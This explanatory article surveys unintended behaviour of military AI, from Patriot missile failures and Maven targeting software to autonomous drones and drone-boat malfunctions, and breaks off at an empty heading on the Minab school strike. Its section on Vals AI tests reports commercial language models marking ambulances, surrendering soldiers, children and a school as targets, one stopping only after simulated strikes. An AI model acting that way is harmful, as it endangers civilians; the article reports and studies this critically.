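# Unintended behaviour of AI in military and information-warfare operations

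## How AI is used in war and influence campaigns, and what counts as unintended

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer weapons and write intelligence reports, and states use it to run covert propaganda campaigns. Some of what these systems do is unintended, meaning that the people who built or relied on them wanted something else. A program may mark a civilian truck as a missile launcher, or an air-defence battery may fire when the officer in charge meant only to get it ready. The problem is older than machine learning. Several of the best-documented cases come from the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose engineers wrote its rules by hand.

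A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information, such as possible targets, for a person who decides. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human action. This definition is nearly the same as the one in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. Some equipment fits the definition in one mode but not in another. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, and much of what outsiders know about its crews comes from that work.

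### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target to identifying it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. Machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following written rules, can now assist with every step. The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, covers most of the cycle. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google was the project's first technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested.

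At a conference in September 2026, a Pentagon official said Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

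Finding a target begins with image recognition. Project Maven used convolutional neural networks for this, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Such a network passes small numerical filters across a picture, detecting edges and textures and then combinations of them, and produces a score for each class of object in its training data. When the score for "missile launcher" passes a set threshold, the software draws a box around the object. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and lowering it catches more real launchers but also mislabels more grain trucks. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account from the US field artillery, lists mobile missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships among the classes that one family of detection programs can find in satellite photographs and radar images. Once a program has processed an image, the detections appear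 in Maven for the whole staff in real time.

A box on a photograph is weak evidence, so the next step is fusion, which matches reports from different sensors that may concern the same object. A radio intercept, a radar return and a shape under a camouflage net, all within a hundred metres and ten minutes of one another, are stronger evidence together than any one alone. Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, infrared sensors and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. On the screen, yellow outlines mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike areas. Fusion helps only to the extent that the sources are independent, because the software may count one error twice if two reports come from the same mistaken observation.

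Software can then rank the candidates by importance or urgency and propose how to attack them. In Maven, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" suggests which aircraft or launcher, with which munition, should take each target. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping and imagery service, said in March 2026 that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also repeats a report that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation, with no breaks. Nobody has said that the corps works at that rate, but at such speeds checking would quickly become the bottleneck.

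In September the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping American forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Epic Fury, about 340 a day. These figures come from the system's owners and supporters, and they measure volume and speed but not errors. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, says that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny, and the same caution applies to these figures.

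OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images at a base in North Carolina while a program scanned the same images for targets. The program suggested a decommissioned tank. The soldiers looked and agreed, and the system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Whether the soldiers' decision amounted to a check on the system depends on what they could see and how long they had.

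Guiding a drone's final approach is a different kind of task because the software runs on the weapon itself. Most small attack drones in Ukraine are flown by a pilot who watches the drone's camera over a radio link. Jamming often breaks this link in the last few hundred metres, and a hill or a row of houses can also block it. Ukrainian and Russian engineers have therefore fitted some drones with a small onboard computer. In the simplest version, the pilot places a marker on the target while the picture is still good. The software stores the pattern of pixels inside the marker, searches each new frame for the best match, and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module of this type. Wood and colleagues discuss such guidance as "last mile targeting", for weapons that have little autonomy or lose contact with their operators.

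Under the American directive, a drone like this would count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the individual target. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone carries a computer on which a trained network both searches for and selects targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon. A drone that only tracks a chosen target can switch from a moving vehicle to a similar one beside it, and with the link down the pilot cannot correct it. A drone that selects its own target can also start with the wrong object. The last step, assessment, is mostly image recognition again. Analysts or software compare pictures from before and after the strike, and a mistake can lead to a second strike on the same place.

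An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. It has its own cycle. The organisers choose an audience and a message, set up websites and social-media accounts that pose as local people or news outlets, and fill them with posts. They use more accounts to share and praise those posts, then watch which ones spread. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, greatly reduce the work of creating and spreading posts. One person can use them to write hundreds of posts in fluent Polish or French, and researchers have warned of AI swarms, groups of automated accounts that coordinate with little human direction. The organisers get far poorer feedback than an artillery officer, who can confirm from the air that a tank has burnt out, because a change in opinion is hard to detect and even harder to trace to a post.

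### Written code and trained networks

Armed forces have used decision-support systems since the 1970s. Wood and colleagues write that the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, which are chains of if-then rules that people wrote and could read. A trained network contains no such rules, which changes what investigators can find after a failure.

The comparison is easier with a failure of written code. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Auditors from the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) examined the software down to selected machine instructions and traced the failure to the way the computer converted time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

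After a Patriot radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and examines only that part of the sky, the "range gate". The prediction uses the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the program had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimals (0.333...), and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer cut off the rest. The piece it lost was tiny, roughly 0.000000095 seconds per tick, but the error grew with every tick since the last restart:

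100 hours = 3,600,000 ticks
3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

The audit's table shows that the range gate had shifted by 55 metres after eight hours of running. After about 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, and the target fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. At 100 hours, the table lists a clock error of 0.3433 seconds and a shift of about 687 metres.

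One rounding rule accounts for the whole error, and anyone with the code and a calculator can check this. Israeli crews had recorded the drift and passed their data to the Army by 11 February. Army officials assumed that other users did not run the system for eight hours at a stretch. They still wrote a correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the barracks were hit. Until then, a restart of 60 to 90 seconds would have set the clock back to zero.

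Now take an image-recognition network that marks a grain silo as a missile launcher. Its developers did not write a description of a launcher. They assembled labelled pictures, often millions of them, and a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the weights. During training a program shows the network a picture, measures how far its answer lies from the label, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

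new weight = old weight − (step size × change in error per unit change in that weight)

After enough repetitions, the answers are mostly right on pictures like those in the training set. An engineer can read every weight in the finished file, but no single weight means "silo", and no line is at fault in the way the rounding rule was at Dhahran, because huge numbers of weights together produce both the mistake and the correct detections. Engineers can cover parts of the picture to see what changes the score, and researchers can sometimes work out what a part of a network responds to. The usual repair, though, is to collect more pictures of silos, then train and test again. Training changes many weights at once, so the new version may fail on something the old one got right.

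The American directive reflects this by requiring tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data, and further testing after changes to the system. But tests cover only the situations that testers think of. When a network with good test results fails in the field, the usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it meets in use. Snow or a new paint scheme may be enough to cause a failure.

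Handwritten software can also fail when conditions differ from what its designers assumed. The Patriot's designers expected it to work for a few hours at one site in Europe, against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. At Dhahran it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles travelling at about five times the speed of sound. Investigators are much more likely to find the wrong assumption when the code is handwritten.

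### Whose intention

Whether a military system's behaviour is unintended depends on whose intentions are meant, and at least four parties have them. The developer intends the system to meet a specification. The operator wants a particular result from a particular action, and the commander wants the operation to achieve its purpose within the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may fire. The state wants the system's use to serve its policy and meet its legal duties. The developer can also be several organisations. Palantir builds Maven, but for several years the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced computer-vision models for it while a separate Pentagon office managed its text functions, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

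The directive distinguishes failures from unintended engagements. A "failure" is a loss of intended function, or a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed", and the listed causes include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. This definition is based mainly on the system's design. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. The developer's intent is not part of this definition. A weapon can therefore fail without an unintended engagement, as at Dhahran, where nothing was fired, or hit the wrong target while every component meets its specification.

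It makes sense to call a system's behaviour unintended by a particular party when it differs from what that party wanted the system to do in that situation. Deliberate misuse can therefore be intended by one party and unintended by another. If a state's propagandists get a commercial language model to write fake news stories, the model has done what they wanted but what its developer forbids. The developer has a misuse problem, while the state has a problem only if the stories contain something it did not order.

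Harm can also come from a system that works as designed. If a commander approves a strike knowing that it will probably kill people nearby, and it does, the decision may be wrong or unlawful, but the software did not misbehave. The line between intended and unintended harm is not always this clear. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as never firing. Each mistaken strike is then unintended, but officials have accepted in advance the rate at which such strikes occur. Similarly, whoever sets the threshold in an image-recognition program makes some false alarms likely, although no one wants any particular one.

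Display design also complicates the question of what counts as unintended. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, notes that the display had no indicator for the rate of change of altitude, although one of the system's engineers had argued for one years before. Crews had to compare readings and calculate the change themselves during combat. Aegis did not fail under a narrow definition of software failure, which counts only code that misses its written requirements. *Machine Failing* argues for a wider definition that includes software its users cannot operate safely. The wider definition seems right for military systems, since the requirements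 themselves may be wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two incidents in the invasion of Iraq illustrate these distinctions. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs how this happened. The Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was almost certainly faulty, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. The battery's own communications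 equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute, followed the rules for self-defence, and fired.

The classification software worked as specified. The operators intended to fire at and hit a missile, and only the actual target was unintended by them, their commanders and both governments. The British inquiry held that the criteria should have been much tighter and fitted to the threat from Iraq. This fix was possible because the criteria were written down. A network trained on missile tracks from around the world might have drawn an equally broad boundary, with no list of criteria for the inquiry to read.

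The second shootdown, in early April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had tried to add a safeguard. Crews kept their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars close together, following the same aircraft, could produce false tracks. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker picked up the F/A-18.

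This engagement was even less intended than the Tornado's, because the operator had not meant to fire at all. It is also hard to attribute to a single fault. The radar picture was false and the order had an effect that the officer did not know of or had forgotten, while the automatic mode worked as designed. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what they were trained to do. His account is more convincing, because if a safeguard turns an order to get ready into an order to fire, someone will eventually forget that it does.

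In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, believing that the radar belonged to an enemy missile site, destroyed it with a missile. No one was hurt. The pilot decided to attack, but the radar's behaviour prompted that decision.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, which would look excellent in a test report. But by Hawley's count, those two aircraft were among only eleven objects the Patriots attacked in the whole campaign. When real targets are rare, even a very reliable classifier can be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends fire, whether it is a neural network or a list of rules.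 The board asked for more operator involvement and control, but Hawley doubts that people can provide it reliably, because they are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds.

Unintended behaviour in war and propaganda takes six main forms. Misrecognition occurs when a system assigns an object to the wrong class, as with the Tornado, or marks a school as a military building. Overreliance, or automation bias, occurs when a person accepts a machine's output without checking it enough. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised the question of whether this had happened. Fabrication, or hallucination, occurs when a language model presents a false statement as fact, for instance in an intelligence report. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues an objective other than the one its makers intended. Escalation is a move to more intense or dangerous conflict,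 and it is unintended when a model recommends or takes such a step against its users' policy. Finally, a public chatbot spreads propaganda without its developer intending it when it repeats a state's false claims to someone who only asked for the news.

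## Machines that pick the wrong target or stop obeying commands

Misrecognition is easiest to understand from the arithmetic an image recogniser performs. A computer stores a black-and-white photograph as a grid of numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A convolutional network lays each of its filters, a small grid of weights, over one patch of the picture at a time, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the results. For example, a filter with three identical rows of −1, 0, 1 gives 3 × (200 − 10) = 570 on a patch whose left column is dark (10) and whose right column is bright (200), but zero on an evenly grey patch. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the right. Later layers do the same arithmetic on the sums from earlier layers, until certain combinations of edges produce a large number for, say, a long tube on wheels.

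The last layer gives one raw number for each class on the developers' list. Many networks turn these numbers into scores with a formula called softmax:

score of a class = e^(raw number of that class) ÷ sum of e^(raw number) over all classes

If the list contains only launcher, truck and house, and the raw numbers are 3, 2 and 0.5, the scores are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. The scores always add up to 1, so the network would divide that total among launcher, truck and house even for a photograph of a grain silo, and launcher might get most of it. Developers can add a "none of these" class, but the network has to learn it from examples too, and no collection of examples covers everything that is not a launcher.

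Maven's models attach a confidence score to each detection, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. A score of 0.69 can be read as a 69 percent chance that the detection is correct only if tests on images like those from the field show that 69 percent of detections with that score are correct. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists the probabilistic nature of such models among the risks of using them to support targeting decisions.

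### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm, meaning a score above the threshold, is less reliable when real targets are rare, as with the Patriot missile systems in 2003. A program might scan 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. If it flags 95 percent of the military objects and 5 percent of the rest, 95 of its alarms will be correct and 495 will be false.

True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
False alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
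Share of alarms that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

About one in six of the program's flags is correct. Its developer could still truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, because it sorted 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate, because only 100 of the objects should be flagged.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real targets. Suppose the program now finds only 80 of the military objects but wrongly flags just half a percent of the others, about 50. Six in ten alarms are then right, and 20 real targets go unnoticed instead of five. The share of objects that are military matters even more than the threshold. Along a front line where half of all objects are military, the original settings would give 4,750 true alarms and 250 false ones, so 95 percent of the alarms would be right. An army that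 tests its software on a range full of tanks and then uses it over a city will therefore get far more false alarms per real target than it did in the test, even if the network's error rates stay the same.

A second sensor can remove many of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. With the same error rates, about 90 true and 25 false alarms pass both checks, so nearly eight in ten are right.

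Errors can also accumulate from one step to the next. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told Democracy Now! that the systems used in the targeting cycle have very low accuracy and feed into one another. If each of three steps is right 90 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole sequence is right only 73 percent of the time.

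### Snow, nets and inflatable tanks

The calculations above hold only if the error rates measured in testing also hold in use. Distribution shift, where the images seen in use differ from the training images, makes those rates unreliable. Training sets the network's weights to respond to whatever separated the classes in the training images, which may include features unrelated to the object. If most photographs of launchers came from summer exercises in a desert, pale sand may raise the launcher score, as the tube and wheels do. Snow hides the sand and can reverse the contrast at the vehicle's edges. The filter described above returns −570 instead of 570 when the bright side of an edge moves from right to left. A network trained on both cases will have learned filters for both, but one trained only on the first may miss the vehicle. A new camera, a lower flying height or smoke can have similar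 effects.

Camouflage and decoys are shifts that an enemy creates on purpose. A net breaks a target's long outline into short, disordered edges, so the detection score drops below the threshold and the software misses the target. An inflatable tank causes a false detection by copying the outline that the network learned, and a small heater inside can imitate a warm engine for an infrared camera. The pixels of a good decoy match the network's examples of tanks, so more training on the same kind of picture will not separate the two. Unlike weather, opponents can adapt to the software, and those who notice which tricks work will use them again.

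CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is more favourable, and says AI software counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. It also says recognition models need continuous updates with real data from the field, because the enemy keeps refining its methods. Both claims can be true if the software's advantage lasts for some time after each update and then shrinks. An accuracy figure would then be of little use without the date of the last retraining.

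Autonomous weapons have had no preparation comparable to that of self-driving cars. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, gathered millions of miles of driving data and tested its cars under human supervision, but they still operate only in limited, carefully mapped areas, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Makers of autonomous weapons also cannot count on a map staying correct, since shelling changes the streets.

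### Machines compared with people

According to CSIS, drones in Ukraine once recognised targets at 300 metres and now do so at an average of one kilometre in combat, or up to two in ideal conditions. Strikes with autonomous navigation are three to four times more likely to succeed.

Neither figure measures how often drones pick the wrong target. A drone can lock on to the wrong vehicle from a kilometre away, and a strike on a misidentified truck may count as a success if the drone hits what it aimed at. Targets are also harder to make out at a distance. If a camera has a 90-degree view and its image is 1,920 pixels wide, a six-metre truck spans about 19 pixels at 300 metres and about six at one kilometre. A narrower view puts more pixels on the truck, but the drone then searches a smaller area.

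There is a serious case that machines could still make fewer mistakes than people. Project Maven began with human mistakes. According to Inside Story, its founder, the Marine officer Drew Cukor, had served in Afghanistan, where poor intelligence led American forces to misidentify targets and caused needless deaths among civilians and soldiers. A network also processes every image the same way, however many it has already seen, and CSIS says automatic recognition relieves drone crews of work that suffers from fatigue, stress and uneven skill.

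That consistency has a drawback, because a thousand drones with the same weights will all mistake the same silo for a launcher. Tired analysts make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague may catch them. A fair comparison would give people and software the same pictures from the same theatre, count misses and false alarms separately, and allow people as much time as they get in real operations. The figures on range and strike success do not show which would do better in such a test.

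### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that resembles a model aeroplane, killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. According to Ukrainian officers, investigators and drone experts cited in a New York Times report, the onboard software then chose the exact point of attack, most likely the propane tanks that it had learned to recognise (Kramer 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

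The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality. The cause of the crash remains unclear, but it may have been a difference between rendered and real streets, a gust of wind, or software with no means of avoiding buildings.

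Ukrainian air-defence commanders and the specialists who examined the wreckage say that no person guided the drone. Their first clue was finding drones with cameras but no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small computers from the American chipmaker Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the data on the module was unencrypted. It included terrain images, which allowed the drone to follow landmarks, and code that showed which kinds of object the software would recognise and attack.

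The code is the strongest of these clues, because it lists target classes, which would have no purpose on a drone that flies only to coordinates. A drone without antennas or radio signals has no pilot on a radio link, but it could be flying to coordinates entered beforehand. A camera and terrain pictures show that it could navigate by sight, but not that it could choose a target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. However, the same module has turned up in several types of Russian weapon, including a new cruise missile, and could just as well run navigation or tracking software.

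The code comes from a party to the war, and outsiders have not been able to check it. The Times photographed the modules in two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article, and The Insider places the modules in the wreckage of other drones. The conclusion about the fatal drone therefore rests partly on its resemblance to the rest of its group. It is still likely, because Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May. Bondar considers the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians.

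The collision with the wall is the only behaviour that clearly departed from the plan. The operators intended to attack the gas station and left the choice of an exact target to the software, and nothing suggests that it chose something they would have rejected. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. The drone that killed people had missed its target, but it would also have endangered people at the station if it had worked. The Zaporizhzhia attack is therefore good evidence that armed forces now use self-targeting weapons, but poor evidence of misrecognition.

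Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it will hit. A weapon that can recognise a crowd and turn away would be better than one that cannot. But the benefit depends on which classes its owners put on the list. In this strike, better recognition of propane tanks would not have made the people beside them any safer. Ukraine is also testing drones in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths so far.

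### What commercial models mark as targets

Small networks on drones recognise only the classes their developers chose, but general-purpose models will attempt almost any request about a picture, including finding military targets. In November 2026 Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published tests of how these models respond to such requests. Its researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, tested 14 models, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian account of the study.

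The researchers built a virtual battlefield in the style of eastern Ukraine and took almost 200 camera views of it from attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones. They used an image model to make the scenes more realistic and added the interference a drone pilot sees on screen. They then asked each model to draw boxes around military targets. The rates below, from Albeu and a report by NDTV, show how often eight of the models marked at least one target when the researchers asked plainly.

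| Model | Developer | Responses with at least one target marked |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% |

These percentages measure the models' willingness to mark targets more than their accuracy, because a box around a tank counts the same as a box around an ambulance. The released pictures also show recognition errors. Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in one scene, and several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

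In another series of tests, the researchers continued the scenario after the models' first answer, showing them synthetic pictures of civilians before and after a strike. In many cases the models went on marking civilians when it was already clear that the strikes were wounding or killing them. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes a run in which Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. Explosives then struck all six in the simulation. The model's output stated only afterwards that its answers seemed to be confirming strikes on people and that it would stop, by which point a refusal was too late to work as a safeguard.

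For the last series, the researchers used real satellite photographs of Minab, the Iranian city where an American strike on a school killed more than 150 people in February 2026. The photographs, from 2024 and 2025, showed the wall that had separated the school from a neighbouring military compound for years. The researchers gave each model the request 32 times in each condition. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*). On plain requests, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69 percent, twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it.

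With only 32 trials, these rates are rough. If the trials are independent, 22 out of 32 is consistent with a true rate of about 51 to 82 percent, and zero out of 32 with a rate of up to about 9 percent. More trials on the same photographs would narrow those ranges but would still cover only one school in one city. A large box around the whole compound might also have counted as marking the school. The models' compliance depended on how the researchers framed the task, so OpenAI's low rates on plain requests may be due more to refusals than to better recognition.

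The tests also suggest that such behaviour can change quickly between versions. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44 to 13 percent. Developers who build on a commercial model therefore cannot assume that test results for one version apply to the next.

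Anthropic replied that the examples clearly broke its rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that it had begun work on further safeguards before the report appeared. Its spokesperson said the tests assess image recognition, not the model's competence or involvement in real operations, and that current frontier models are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits the uses Vals simulated, suspends accounts that break its policies, and is preparing more safeguards against misuse with drones.

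Anthropic's point about real operations is fair, because the researchers used public versions of the models, without the legal checks and human review of a real targeting process, and had no access to the versions that companies tailor for governments. The tests also don't link any of the models to the real strike on Minab. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that large models are too slow, and drone computers too weak, for the models to steer an attack in real time. Vals sees a more immediate risk in using the models to label large amounts of combat video, which developers could then use to train small networks for drones. If a large model marks ambulances as military vehicles, a network trained on its labels will learn to do the same. That network will run on the drone itself, so no company can stop it by suspending an account.

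Two months earlier, Anthropic's own researchers had reported in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) that models could do some military and intelligence work that only a few highly trained experts could do before, such as finding where people are from fragmentary information. A model can therefore be very useful to an intelligence officer and still mark a school as a target, which makes its mistakes harder to predict from its successes.

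### Vehicles that ignore or misread commands

Unmanned vehicles can also malfunction in tasks that don't involve recognising targets. In May 2025 the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, control software from the American company Anduril, when some of them rejected their inputs and idled. Crews worked through the night and were still towing the idled boats to shore at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* repeats this account from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, a summary of the same report, says that more than a dozen boats idled. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise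 safely.

These boats became a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise when they stopped on open water, although stopping is a sensible default for a vehicle that cannot process its orders. Designers of armed vehicles face the same difficulty, because the safest response to a fault depends on what is around the vehicle at the time, whether that response is to stop, return or carry on.

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a Navy drone boat out to sea in Channel Islands Harbor, California, when the drone boat's engine started unexpectedly. The drone boat surged past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the drone boat had received an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or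 a machine had sent it. The drone boat may have correctly carried out the command it received, like the Patriot battery that fired when its officer meant only to get it ready.

Some weeks later, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat rammed it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The two boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters obtained videos of the crash. A person with direct knowledge of both the collision and the capsizing told Reuters they were caused by a mix of software failure and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. If this account is right, the faults lay in the connections between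 programs, which can fail even when each supplier's part passes its own tests.

Aircraft have had similar trouble. In tests for the US Air Force in November 2025, one of Anduril's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet to the ground and another spiralled down soon afterwards, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. That August, an interceptor drone, used against other drones, had crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled in Ukraine with a problem that resembles distribution shift, but in a whole aircraft. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misjudged how terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans.

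Anduril answered that test failures are a natural and intentional part of development and that the reported ones were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests. It also said the improved Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, had addressed the early problems. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty*, its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said established contractors were trying to undermine the company.

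Anduril's reply is reasonable for failures in tests. It is better to find a fault off California than in a war, and a company that reported no failures would probably be testing too gently. The reply is less convincing for the early Ghost, because Ukrainian soldiers found those faults in combat. The "tiny fraction" is also hard to judge. Anduril says the Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours, but it has not given the results of those flights, and Reuters could not establish how many Altius tests had failed. A count of failures per flight, with jamming and bad weather listed separately, would let buyers judge the claim.

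## People who trust a targeting system too much

Software that passes all its tests can still contribute to a mistaken strike if its users expect it to check something it does not. This overreliance, or automation bias, is separate from any fault in the software. Suppose a program marks a grain silo as a launcher, and an analyst approves the target without looking at the photograph on screen. The wrong label is a software fault, and the approval is overreliance. The analyst would have relied on the program just as much if the label had been right, but nobody would have noticed.

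How much checking an output needs depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm a mistake could do. A person can reasonably accept a spelling correction at a glance, but not a target. Psychologists distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Omission errors are harder to notice, because when there is no alarm, the machine may have checked and found nothing, or it may never have checked. The American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab probably involved both kinds of error.

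### The strike on the school in Minab

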